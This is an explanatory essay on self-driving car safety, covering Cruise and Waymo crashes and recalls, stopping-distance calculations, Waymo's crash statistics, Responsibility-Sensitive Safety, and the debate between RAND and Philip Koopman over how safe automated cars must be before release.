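A situation can be rare because several ordinary events happen in an unusual order. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

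Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor collision. Here it was dangerous because of what had just happened, which the software had misunderstood. A test that ended at the first impact would have missed the more avoidable part of the harm. Cruise had not found and corrected this response beforehand.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay still after certain collisions. It estimated that, without the change, such a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A developer could easily drive several million miles without having one.

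Engineers cannot test every sequence of events because the number of combinations grows too quickly as sequences get longer. With 50 basic events, there are 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered sequences of three, before counting variations in speed, distance or weather. Engineers have to choose which sequences to test, and they are most likely to choose those they can imagine or have already seen.

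Waymo had a less serious failure of this type on May 8, 2026. According to AutoSpies, a robotaxi stopped at an intersection when one of the police officers directing traffic by hand signalled to it. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had responded correctly to the signal but did not keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6 and issued a separate recall for this fault.

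### Partial repairs and new faults

In the model of rare situations, each repair removes every failure of its kind. If each repair removed only 80% of them and engineers did not return to the fault, 49% of the original failure rate would remain after 100 million miles, instead of 37%.

Repairs are often partial because the same visible mistake can have several causes, and removing one leaves the others. A car may pass a school bus because it fails to detect the stop arm, because it calculates that it is blocking the bus, or because a remote worker gives the wrong answer. Engineers also tend to learn about the most frequent cause first, and may notice the others only after removing it.

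The freeway repair may have had a similar gap. Waymo improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On November 6, the police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. This can happen on an open freeway with no cones or workers, so an improvement limited to construction zones might not apply. Neither Waymo nor California has published enough detail to show whether this was the reason.

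A change can also disturb behaviour that worked before. The school-bus fault appeared because engineers changed the prediction software, and the cars then used an older feature at the wrong time. The update may have improved driving overall while making it worse around school buses. An average score across all tests could easily hide the decline, since stopped school buses are a small part of city driving.

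Developers therefore repeat old tests on each new version, a practice called regression testing. It works well for behaviour that engineers have thought to test, but is less reliable for interactions between features, because a test for one feature may not include the situation in which another interferes with it. Software with 200 features has 19,900 pairs that might interact.

### Flooded streets in new cities

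A fleet can also start to fail more often because its surroundings change. Waymo drove for years in dry Phoenix before expanding to cities such as San Antonio and Houston, where heavy rain can flood a road quickly.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water in the same city on April 4.

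The sensors had worked well enough to identify the danger. The fault was in how the software responded, because on faster roads it could slow down for deep water without stopping. More accurate detection alone would not have kept the car out of the creek.

Waymo had no complete software repair ready, so on the same day it restricted where and when its cars could drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Its recall of 3,791 cars, filed on May 6, described these limits as an interim remedy.

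About two weeks later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Restricting operating conditions works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. It can exclude a low crossing that often floods, but a blocked drain may flood a street that has never flooded before.

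Freeway service similarly brought new exposure. The construction-zone recall covered driving systems produced since March 2022, but the public could not take driverless freeway rides until November 2025. A weakness in recognising closed freeway lanes could have been in the software for years without affecting a passenger.

A small amount of driving in new conditions can have a large effect on the average failure rate. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 failures per million miles in its established cities and 10 in a new type of weather. If 5% of its miles are in that weather, the overall rate is 0.975, almost double the rate in the established cities. A Good-Turing estimate based only on the older miles would not predict this increase, because it covers only new situations that arise under the same conditions.

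### One fault in many cars

Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same situation, while human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Shared software is why seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day.

The number of incidents is less informative than it appears when several incidents share a cause. Waymo's filing describes 13 construction-zone events in April and May 2026, but they happened on only three days, with one, five and seven events. If all 13 were independent, the total would typically vary by chance by about √13, or 3.6. If each day's events had a single shared cause, the typical variation would be √(1² + 5² + 7²), or about 8.7, which is 2.4 times as large. A quiet month would then be much weaker evidence that the problem had gone away.

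A problem that affects many cars at once can also overwhelm the people meant to help. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reported that Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power outages in San Francisco in December 2025. Many cars stopping at once can block a district, including its emergency vehicles, while one car stopped at a dark traffic light is a minor obstruction.

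Suppose 800 cars each send remote staff a request for help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to handle. On average, about seven workers are busy at a time. If an outage causes every car to send a request once every ten minutes, 80 workers are needed. With only 20 available, requests pile up and most of the cars wait. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this, because the failure depends on how many other cars need help at the same time.

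Shared software also lets engineers correct a fault in every car within days, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash does little to improve anyone else's driving. But a bad update can spread just as widely. Waymo deployed its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days. Staged deployment gives a company a chance to notice a new problem before every car has the update, but it is less useful for rare faults, which may not appear until long after the last car has received it.

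### Falling rates and rising totals

Total crashes can rise even while the cars become safer. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to November 19. Those figures include crashes that other people caused and are not adjusted for mileage.

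As a fleet grows, rare faults also start to occur regularly, which Musk pointed out after the Williston crash. If Waymo's fleet drove 10 billion miles a year, it would have about 110 serious-injury crashes a year at its present rate, or 55 at half that rate. Human drivers would have about 2,100 over the same distance, according to Waymo's benchmark.

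## Which crashes would remain even with good driving software?

Two kinds of crash would remain even if driving software never made a mistake. A person can step into the road too close for the car to stop in time, and another driver can hit the car. Slower driving makes the first kind rarer and less severe, but it makes every trip longer and does little about the second kind. Nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record are rear-end collisions, and in most of those another driver probably hit the Waymo taxi.

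### How far a car travels before it stops

A car keeps moving at full speed until it starts to brake. At speed v, with a reaction time of t, it covers a distance of vt. If it then brakes at a constant rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop and its average speed is v/2, so it covers a further v²/(2a). The total is:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose an automated car is driving at 40 km/h (25 mph, or 11.1 metres per second). It needs 0.3 seconds to detect a danger and start braking, and it then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It travels 3.3 metres before braking and 8.8 metres while braking, so it stops in about 12 metres.

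If a child steps out 8 metres ahead, the car has only 4.7 metres left to brake. Its speed after that distance is √(v² − 2a × 4.7), or 7.6 metres per second, so it hits the child at about 27 km/h. It would have stopped in time only if it had been travelling below about 31 km/h.

| Speed when the child appears | Stopping distance | Speed at impact, child 8 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3.9 metres | No impact |
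| 30 km/h | 7.5 metres | No impact |
| 40 km/h | 12.2 metres | 27 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 17.9 metres | 42 km/h |

Small differences in speed matter a great deal when a car can only just avoid a crash. At 31 km/h the car just avoids the child, but at 40 km/h it hits the child at 27 km/h.

Better software can shorten the reaction time but cannot give the tyres more grip. At 40 km/h, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 16.7 metres before braking, and would hit a child 8 metres ahead at full speed. Even a car that reacted instantly would have to be going slower than 38 km/h to stop in that distance. On a wet road where the car can brake at 4 m/s², the limit with a 0.3-second reaction time is 25 km/h.

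The safe speed also depends on how close a hidden person might be. If a child could step out 4 metres ahead, the car has to stay below about 20 km/h on a dry road, or 13 km/h if the distance is 2 metres. A 5-kilometre trip takes 7.5 minutes at 40 km/h, 15 minutes at 20 km/h and 23 minutes at 13 km/h. On a street lined with parked cars, a child could appear at almost any distance, so no useful speed removes the risk completely.

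Developers therefore have to decide how cautiously a car should drive in each situation. It can reasonably drive faster on an empty street at night than past a school in the morning, if its software can distinguish the two.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the crash from school and vehicle video. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

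The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but the front right of the car hit the child. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The NTSB reports minor injuries that did not require medical transport, while Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) cites Santa Monica police as saying first responders reported no injuries. It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

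Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

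The estimate is plausible. If the human driver and the software both braked at 7 m/s², the human would need to react only about 0.3 seconds later to account for the difference between 14 and 6 mph. The car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the faster reaction may have spared the girl a serious injury.

But the model starts when the girl becomes visible, with the car already travelling at 17 mph. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving car safety, argues that the comparison should instead be with a careful and competent driver who slows down when the surroundings look risky, before any child is in view. Children routinely get out of cars outside a school in the morning.

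By Waymo's own figures, driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed, v², by the same amount whatever the starting speed, provided the car doesn't stop first. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, v² is 225, so a car starting at that speed, with the same reaction time and braking, would have stopped before reaching the girl. This assumes that she appeared at the same distance, although a slower car would have reached that point slightly later.

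The comparison with 15 mph is relevant because the crash happened about 40 feet after the car left a 15 mph zone, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. The car was going well under 25 mph but faster than 15 mph. Waymo's claim that its software reacted faster than an attentive person is therefore compatible with Koopman's claim that a more cautious driver would not have hit the girl.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, five days after the crash. According to the opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time of day, the school and the children nearby. The investigation also covers speed limits, how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, and how the company responded after the impact. The document describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas NTSB says the girl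 passed between two vehicles in the queue.

NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone, and how the cars recognise such zones and detect children and groups of children. Waymo left the answers blank in the public copy of its reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software was supposed to slow down in these conditions. NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March 2026. Reuters mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November without reporting an outcome.

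### Crashes that other drivers start

In July 2026, a woman was critically injured in a crash involving a Waymo car on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles. According to Waymo, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), another car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. If that account is right, the Waymo had no part in starting the crash and may have had little time or space to avoid the other car.

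Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision, even if the worst injury happened before the taxi became involved. The table below shows Waymo's injury crashes by type through June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
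| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Other listed types | 20 | 3 | 85% |

These types account for 167 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. All the reductions in the table are statistically significant, and the smallest is for front-to-rear crashes. Such crashes would make up about 17% of injury crashes for human drivers, but they make up 48% for Waymo. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share for Waymo, at 8% compared with 39% for human drivers.

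The intersection figures suggest that the taxis avoid many crashes that other drivers start. Suppose one of the two drivers causes each intersection crash. Taxis that never caused a crash, but were no better than people at avoiding the ones other drivers cause, would have had 202 crashes, about half as many as human drivers. Waymo's cars had 15. They can often see a driver running a red light early enough to brake or to wait before entering the intersection.

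A car waiting at a red light has far fewer options when someone approaches too fast from behind, because it may have no room to move forward and steering into another lane could cause a different crash. The taxis had 88 front-to-rear crashes, which is close to half of 169 and roughly the number expected if they never hit the vehicle ahead but other drivers hit them as often as they hit human-driven cars.

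Waymo does not publish how many of the 88 front-to-rear injury crashes involved another driver hitting its taxi. Teoh and colleagues studied police-reportable crashes up to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. If injury crashes followed the same pattern, another driver would have hit the taxi in about 87% of the 88 crashes, or 76.

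Crashes serious enough to set off an airbag show a similar pattern. Front-to-rear, head-on and secondary crashes account for 62 of Waymo's 80 airbag crashes, compared with 100 of the 437 expected with human drivers. Waymo had 9 head-on airbag crashes compared with 13 expected, and 19 secondary ones compared with 30 expected, but neither difference is statistically significant. When a driver crosses the centre line, an oncoming car may be unable to avoid the crash.

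How hard the car in front brakes can still affect whether the car behind hits it. Suppose a taxi and the car following it are travelling at 40 km/h, one second apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles brake at 7 m/s², the second car hits the stationary taxi at about 32 km/h. If the taxi brakes half as hard, the driver behind can stop in time. But the taxi then needs 17.6 metres to stop instead of 8.8, which would be much more dangerous for a child in front of it.

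Software can adjust how hard it brakes based on the traffic behind, and it can avoid braking for objects that aren't there. Automatic emergency braking in the following vehicle would help too. Waymo says it reduces crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead by about 50%. As more human-driven cars have it, robotaxis should be hit from behind less often, even if their own software does not change.

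### Waymo's replay of fatal crashes in Chandler

Before its service was large enough to provide much data, Waymo examined crashes started by other drivers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. In some crashes they tried the car in both positions, which gave 91 simulations.

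| Role of the simulated Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the driver who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces the driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

When another driver started the conflict, the Waymo car still crashed in 18% of the simulations. In the three cases with no improvement, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Crashes of this type later became the largest group in Waymo's road data.

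The samples are small. With seven crashes in 39 simulations, the true share of unavoidable crashes could be from about 8% to 34%. Even with 52 successes out of 52, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

The choice of cases also favours the software. Human drivers had crashed in every case, so the study could show where the software would do better than they did, but not how often it would crash in situations that people normally handle without difficulty, such as approaching a stopped school bus. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because Waymo has changed its software many times and has a record on real roads.

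### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A developer whose car cannot avoid every crash might still try to prove that it will never cause one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) attempted this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which had supplied the camera chip in Joshua Brown's Tesla. Their method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns ordinary ideas about careful driving into mathematical rules.

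The rules require a car to keep a safe distance, avoid cutting in recklessly, and take care where its view is limited. It must give up its right of way when another driver fails to yield. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

gap = v₁r + ½pr² + (v₁ + pr)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and r is the response time. During that time, the car behind could accelerate at up to p. It then brakes at b or more, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

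The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. The formula therefore extends the ordinary stopping-distance calculation to a moving obstacle.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with r = 0.5 seconds, p = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, the vehicle behind still has room to stop.

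The proof carries this safety forward from one moment to the next. If the gap is large enough now, and the car responds correctly as soon as the gap becomes too small, the car will not hit the vehicle ahead. The other rules extend the reasoning to lane changes, intersections and hidden road users. If everyone on the road followed all the rules, and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

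A single car that follows the rules gets a weaker guarantee. It will not cause a crash, according to the method's definition of responsibility, but other people can still crash into it. The 2017 paper gives the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a highway. If one swerves into it, the car cannot avoid the crash, whatever its software does.

The assumptions can also fail. If the vehicle ahead hits a concrete barrier, it stops much more abruptly than B allows. With the 40-metre gap above, a car that followed the formula's worst case and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit the wreck at about 51 km/h. On ice, the car behind might not reach 4 m/s². The car also has to detect where the other vehicles are, so a correct formula would not have saved Brown.

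More cautious assumptions make the guarantee stronger but reduce the flow of traffic. If the developer assumes that the car behind can also brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap falls from 40 metres to 13. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 4,000 cars an hour instead of 1,600. The larger gap gives more protection when the brakes or the road are worse than expected, but other drivers are more likely to cut into it.

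The same choice arises with hidden pedestrians. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car must be careful where it cannot see, but someone still has to decide how fast a hidden child might run and how close to the road she might be. In Santa Monica, those assumptions could have determined whether 17 mph counted as safe.

### Do human errors cause 94% of crashes?

Supporters of self-driving cars have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes, sometimes implying that automation would prevent nearly all of them. The number comes from a short NHTSA report by Singh (2015), *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. Investigators for the survey examined 5,470 American crashes from 2005 to 2007 in detail, often at the scene.

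For each crash, the investigators identified a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They assigned this reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in another 2%. They could not determine it in the remaining 2%. According to the report, the critical reason is not necessarily the cause of the crash and does not assign fault.

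If a driver enters a badly marked curve too fast on worn tyres and leaves the road, investigators record one critical reason, probably the driver's speed. Clearer markings or better tyres might also have prevented the crash. So even if the critical reason is assigned to drivers in 94% of crashes, other measures might prevent more than 6%.

Replacing the driver would not necessarily prevent the other 94% either. An automated system can make its own mistakes, including some that a person would rarely make. And when only some cars are automated, other people on the road still make mistakes.

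In 2020, IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby used crashes from the same survey to estimate how many would disappear if every vehicle were self-driving. Their paper, *What Humanlike Errors Do Autonomous Vehicles Need to Avoid to Maximize Safety?*, grouped drivers' errors by the part of the driving task that went wrong. Errors of sensing and perceiving alone, such as distraction or failing to notice a hazard, accounted for 24% of crashes. Incapacitation, such as from alcohol or sleep, accounted for another 10%.

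The researchers concluded that automated cars would prevent about a third of crashes if their only advantages over human drivers were perfect perception and never being drunk or tired. The other two-thirds also involved mistakes such as misjudging what another driver would do, going too fast for the conditions, or making the wrong evasive manoeuvre. Planning and decision errors, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of crashes. Automated cars would prevent those crashes only if developers put safety ahead of passengers' wishes for a faster trip.

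Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that the one-third estimate wrongly assumed the cars would prevent only crashes caused by perception errors or driver incapacitation. Developers also design them to obey speed limits and other traffic laws. The group said the study's data showed that automation could prevent about 72% of crashes if those involving speeding or other violations were counted.

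The IIHS figure covers only what perception and alertness would achieve, while the industry's figure assumes that automated cars also obey the law consistently. The school-bus violations in Austin show that cars can break a law even when their developer intends them to obey it. Neither estimate includes new crashes caused by faulty software.

Waymo's road record supports the industry's view that automation can prevent much more than a third of crashes, at least on the city streets where its taxis drive. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes is larger than the 72% in the industry's reply, although the human benchmark and the survey cover different crashes and roads. Waymo achieved this while sharing those streets with human drivers, whose mistakes would become less common if more cars were automated. Fewer mistakes could reduce the rear-end crashes that now dominate Waymo's record, but a car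 at normal speed still couldn't stop in time for a child who runs out a few metres ahead.

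## How safe must a car be before it is allowed on the road?

The United Nations, Britain and California adopted or drafted new rules for self-driving cars in 2026. Developers must present a reasoned case that the car is safe enough, support it with tests, and keep monitoring the car in service. None of the rules centres on a crash rate that a developer must prove before release. How safe is "safe enough" remains in dispute. Researchers at RAND argued in 2017 for allowing cars on the road once they are slightly safer than the average driver, because waiting for much safer ones could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths. Critics reply that the cars do need to be safer on average, but that this is not enough.

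### The argument for early release

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared letting consumers use self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver against waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The model behind the comparison, which Kalra and Groves (2017) describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, estimates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. The user supplies the assumptions: how fast total driving grows, how safe ordinary cars become, how quickly self-driving cars spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive improvements. In simplified form, ignoring extra travel:

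lives saved in a year = deaths without self-driving cars × their share of miles × their safety advantage

Road crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States in 2025. At that level, self-driving cars would save about 370 lives a year if they did 10% of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, and about 26,000 if they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer. How much safer the cars are on their first day therefore matters much less than how soon they become both common and very safe.

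RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios that the researchers examined.

| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% better by 2035 | Nearly perfect |
| Cars do 80% of US driving | After 40 years | After 30 years |
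| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 520,000 more lives in this scenario, even though people adopt the delayed cars faster. Waiting did not save more lives over the long term under any of the conditions the researchers tried, and early release saved more over the short term in nearly all of them, according to report passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

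Part of the long-term result follows from the study's assumptions. If the cars are safer than people from the first day, and early release never slows their improvement, releasing them earlier can hardly increase deaths over several decades. Deaths could still rise, mainly if people travel more. If self-driving cars did all the driving and were 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in miles would cancel the benefit.

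The model is used to explore assumptions, not to predict what will happen. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said neither he nor those companies influenced the report, which went through peer review.

More recent supporters start from road data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes the argument of Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who considers the adoption of self-driving cars an urgent public health matter. He cited Waymo's record over nearly 100 million miles, in which its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A measured reduction of that size is a much firmer basis for release than an assumed 10%, but it supports releasing only Waymo's cars, and only on similar streets.

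### Do cars improve with deployment?

Early release is most valuable if driving on public roads makes the cars better. RAND reasoned that learned software improves with exposure to varied roads and weather, and that small test fleets gain this exposure slowly. Kalra and Groves considered it implausible that cars would improve rapidly without widespread deployment.

Waymo's early record is evidence against that last step. After only 7.1 million rider-only miles, its rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark, according to a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that Jang cites. Waymo had therefore passed the stricter 75% threshold for injuries while its service was still small. But 7.1 million miles are far too few to show whether it had also passed that threshold for deaths.

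Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes has changed little since. It was 82% over the 220 million miles to the end of March 2026 and still 82% over the 271.3 million miles to the end of June. Both figures are cumulative, so recent progress changes them slowly. If the human benchmark stayed constant, an 80% reduction over the first 100 million miles and 82% over the whole distance imply about 83% for the later miles. The remaining rate of injury crashes would then have fallen by about a sixth. In RAND's early-release scenario, it falls to a ninth of its starting level in 15 years. Waymo also moved into new cities during this period, so the average could have stayed steady even if safety improved within each city.

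Data from several companies are less conclusive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combined incidents with the miles companies reported in California from 2020 to 2024. Incidents averaged 1.67 per million miles, and the rate fell by an estimated 0.023 per million miles each month. Over five years, that would add up to a fall of about 1.4, which is large compared with the average. But the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are compatible with either rapid improvement or no improvement.

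Deployment reveals faults, as Waymo's recalls show, but finding a fault doesn't guarantee that a correction will fix it. The NTSB is investigating incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after every Waymo car had received the correction.

If developers learn less from deployment than RAND assumed, the case for releasing a car that is only 10% safer than human drivers becomes weaker. There is still a case for releasing one that is already much safer, because it saves lives from the start. A regulator also could not confirm a 10% margin in advance, because by RAND's calculation it would take around 50 billion miles of driving to detect a 10% improvement in the death rate. A car that was 10% more dangerous than human drivers might be mistaken for one that was 10% safer. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to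 tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

### Harm that an average can hide

Philip Koopman accepts that self-driving cars should have a lower crash rate than human drivers but denies that this is enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car becomes autonomous and US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on marked crosswalks near schools, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He thinks the public would rightly refuse to accept this result despite the fall in total deaths.

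He gives a less extreme version in which robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600, still well below the present total for all road users. People who could not afford robotaxis would bear most of the added risk.

Defenders of early release can reply that rejecting such cars would also kill people. In the first example, keeping human drivers would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, and those victims matter too, even if they have nothing obvious in common. Koopman answers that society does not have to choose between the two groups of victims, because a pattern as clear as children dying at red lights points to a fault that the developer could correct. He would make the correction a condition of release. This is persuasive when a correction is available soon. If it would take ten years, many people could die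 because of the condition, and his argument does not settle how to weigh those deaths.

Waymo's data so far show no shift of risk onto people outside the car. Its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each at least 82% below the human benchmark. But these categories do not separate out children or construction workers, who are most exposed to the school-bus and construction-zone faults.

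### Negligence in a single case

A person who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend the act by pointing to 20 years of safe driving. Koopman argues that a company likewise should not be able to excuse a reckless manoeuvre by its software with a good average safety record. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists negligence and the transfer of risk from one group to another among the reasons why "better than a human driver" is an incomplete definition of safety.

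Koopman wants developers to show that their cars do what a skilled defensive driver would do, including avoiding crashes that would be another driver's fault. Suppose another driver runs a red light, and the self-driving car detects this in time to stop but carries on and is hit. Koopman would count this as a failure by the self-driving car, even though the other driver is at fault, because it could have avoided the crash.

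Koopman concedes that counting a fleet's mistakes is complicated. A human driver can lose a licence after a few serious violations, but Waymo equates its 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. If regulators treated the whole fleet as one driver, even excellent software would soon lose its licence. Treating each car as a separate driver could let the same fault recur in thousands of cars without any one of them reaching the limit. A limit per million miles, combined with a duty to correct any repeated violation, would avoid both problems.

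### Public expectations and the risk of a backlash

RAND noted in 2017 that studies found little public tolerance for mistakes by machines. Koopman cites a survey from early 2025 by AAA, the American motoring organisation, in which a consistent majority were afraid of self-driving technology. Such surveys show that people are worried, but they do not directly show what crash rate people would accept.

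Supporters of early release think demanding near-perfection is a harmful mistake that experience will correct. Koopman thinks part of the fear of self-driving cars is reasonable, because the reported cases of cars blocking fire engines or passing school buses are real safety problems. It is also reasonable to demand more of software than of one driver, because a single software error can affect a whole fleet.

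Public reaction to crashes can change how many lives self-driving cars save. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", possibly causing the greatest loss of life over time. She concluded that the cars should probably be released when they are between just better than the average driver and nearly perfect. In 2023, Cruise stopped its driverless service after a single notorious crash.

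RAND's two scenarios allow a rough calculation. Suppose that early release would save 1.1 million lives, or none if it caused a backlash, and that delayed release would save 580,000 with no risk of a backlash. Early release would still save more lives on average if the chance of a backlash were below 47%. But a short delay that greatly reduced this chance could save more lives than it lost, which supports Kalra's middle position.

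Zipper (2026) raises a different objection in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, arguing that even if self-driving cars prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. This matters for how governments allocate money and attention, but it is a weaker reason to keep a safer car off the road, unless the car displaces safer forms of travel. Koopman raises that concern about public transport, because a robotaxi as safe as an ordinary car is still more dangerous per passenger mile than a bus or train.

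### Four possible thresholds

| Threshold | What a car must achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | No more harm per mile than human drivers on comparable roads | The average includes drunk, tired and distracted people |
| Careful and competent driver | Driving at least as good as that of an attentive, law-abiding person | Nobody has a reliable crash rate for such a person |
| Best available technology | Safety at least equal to the best comparable system in service | New companies need far more miles to show it |
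| No unreasonable risk | Known hazards reduced to an acceptable level | Someone has to decide what is unreasonable |

Engineers call the average-driver test "positive risk balance". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually state it in terms of deaths, but recommends counting injuries too and checking whether the car puts pedestrians or other vulnerable people at greater risk.

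The more often people drive badly, the more the average crash rate understates how safely good drivers drive. Suppose people are impaired for 2% of the miles they drive and crash ten times as often per mile when impaired. The average crash rate is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 times the rate of unimpaired drivers. A car 10% safer than average would crash about 6% more often than an unimpaired driver. It would reduce crashes overall but increase the risk for someone who always drives sober and switches to it.

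The standard of a careful and competent driver avoids this problem because assessors judge how the car behaves. They can ask whether it slowed down near a school, even if no child ran out. But two assessors may disagree about what a careful driver would have done, as Waymo and Koopman did over the Santa Monica crash.

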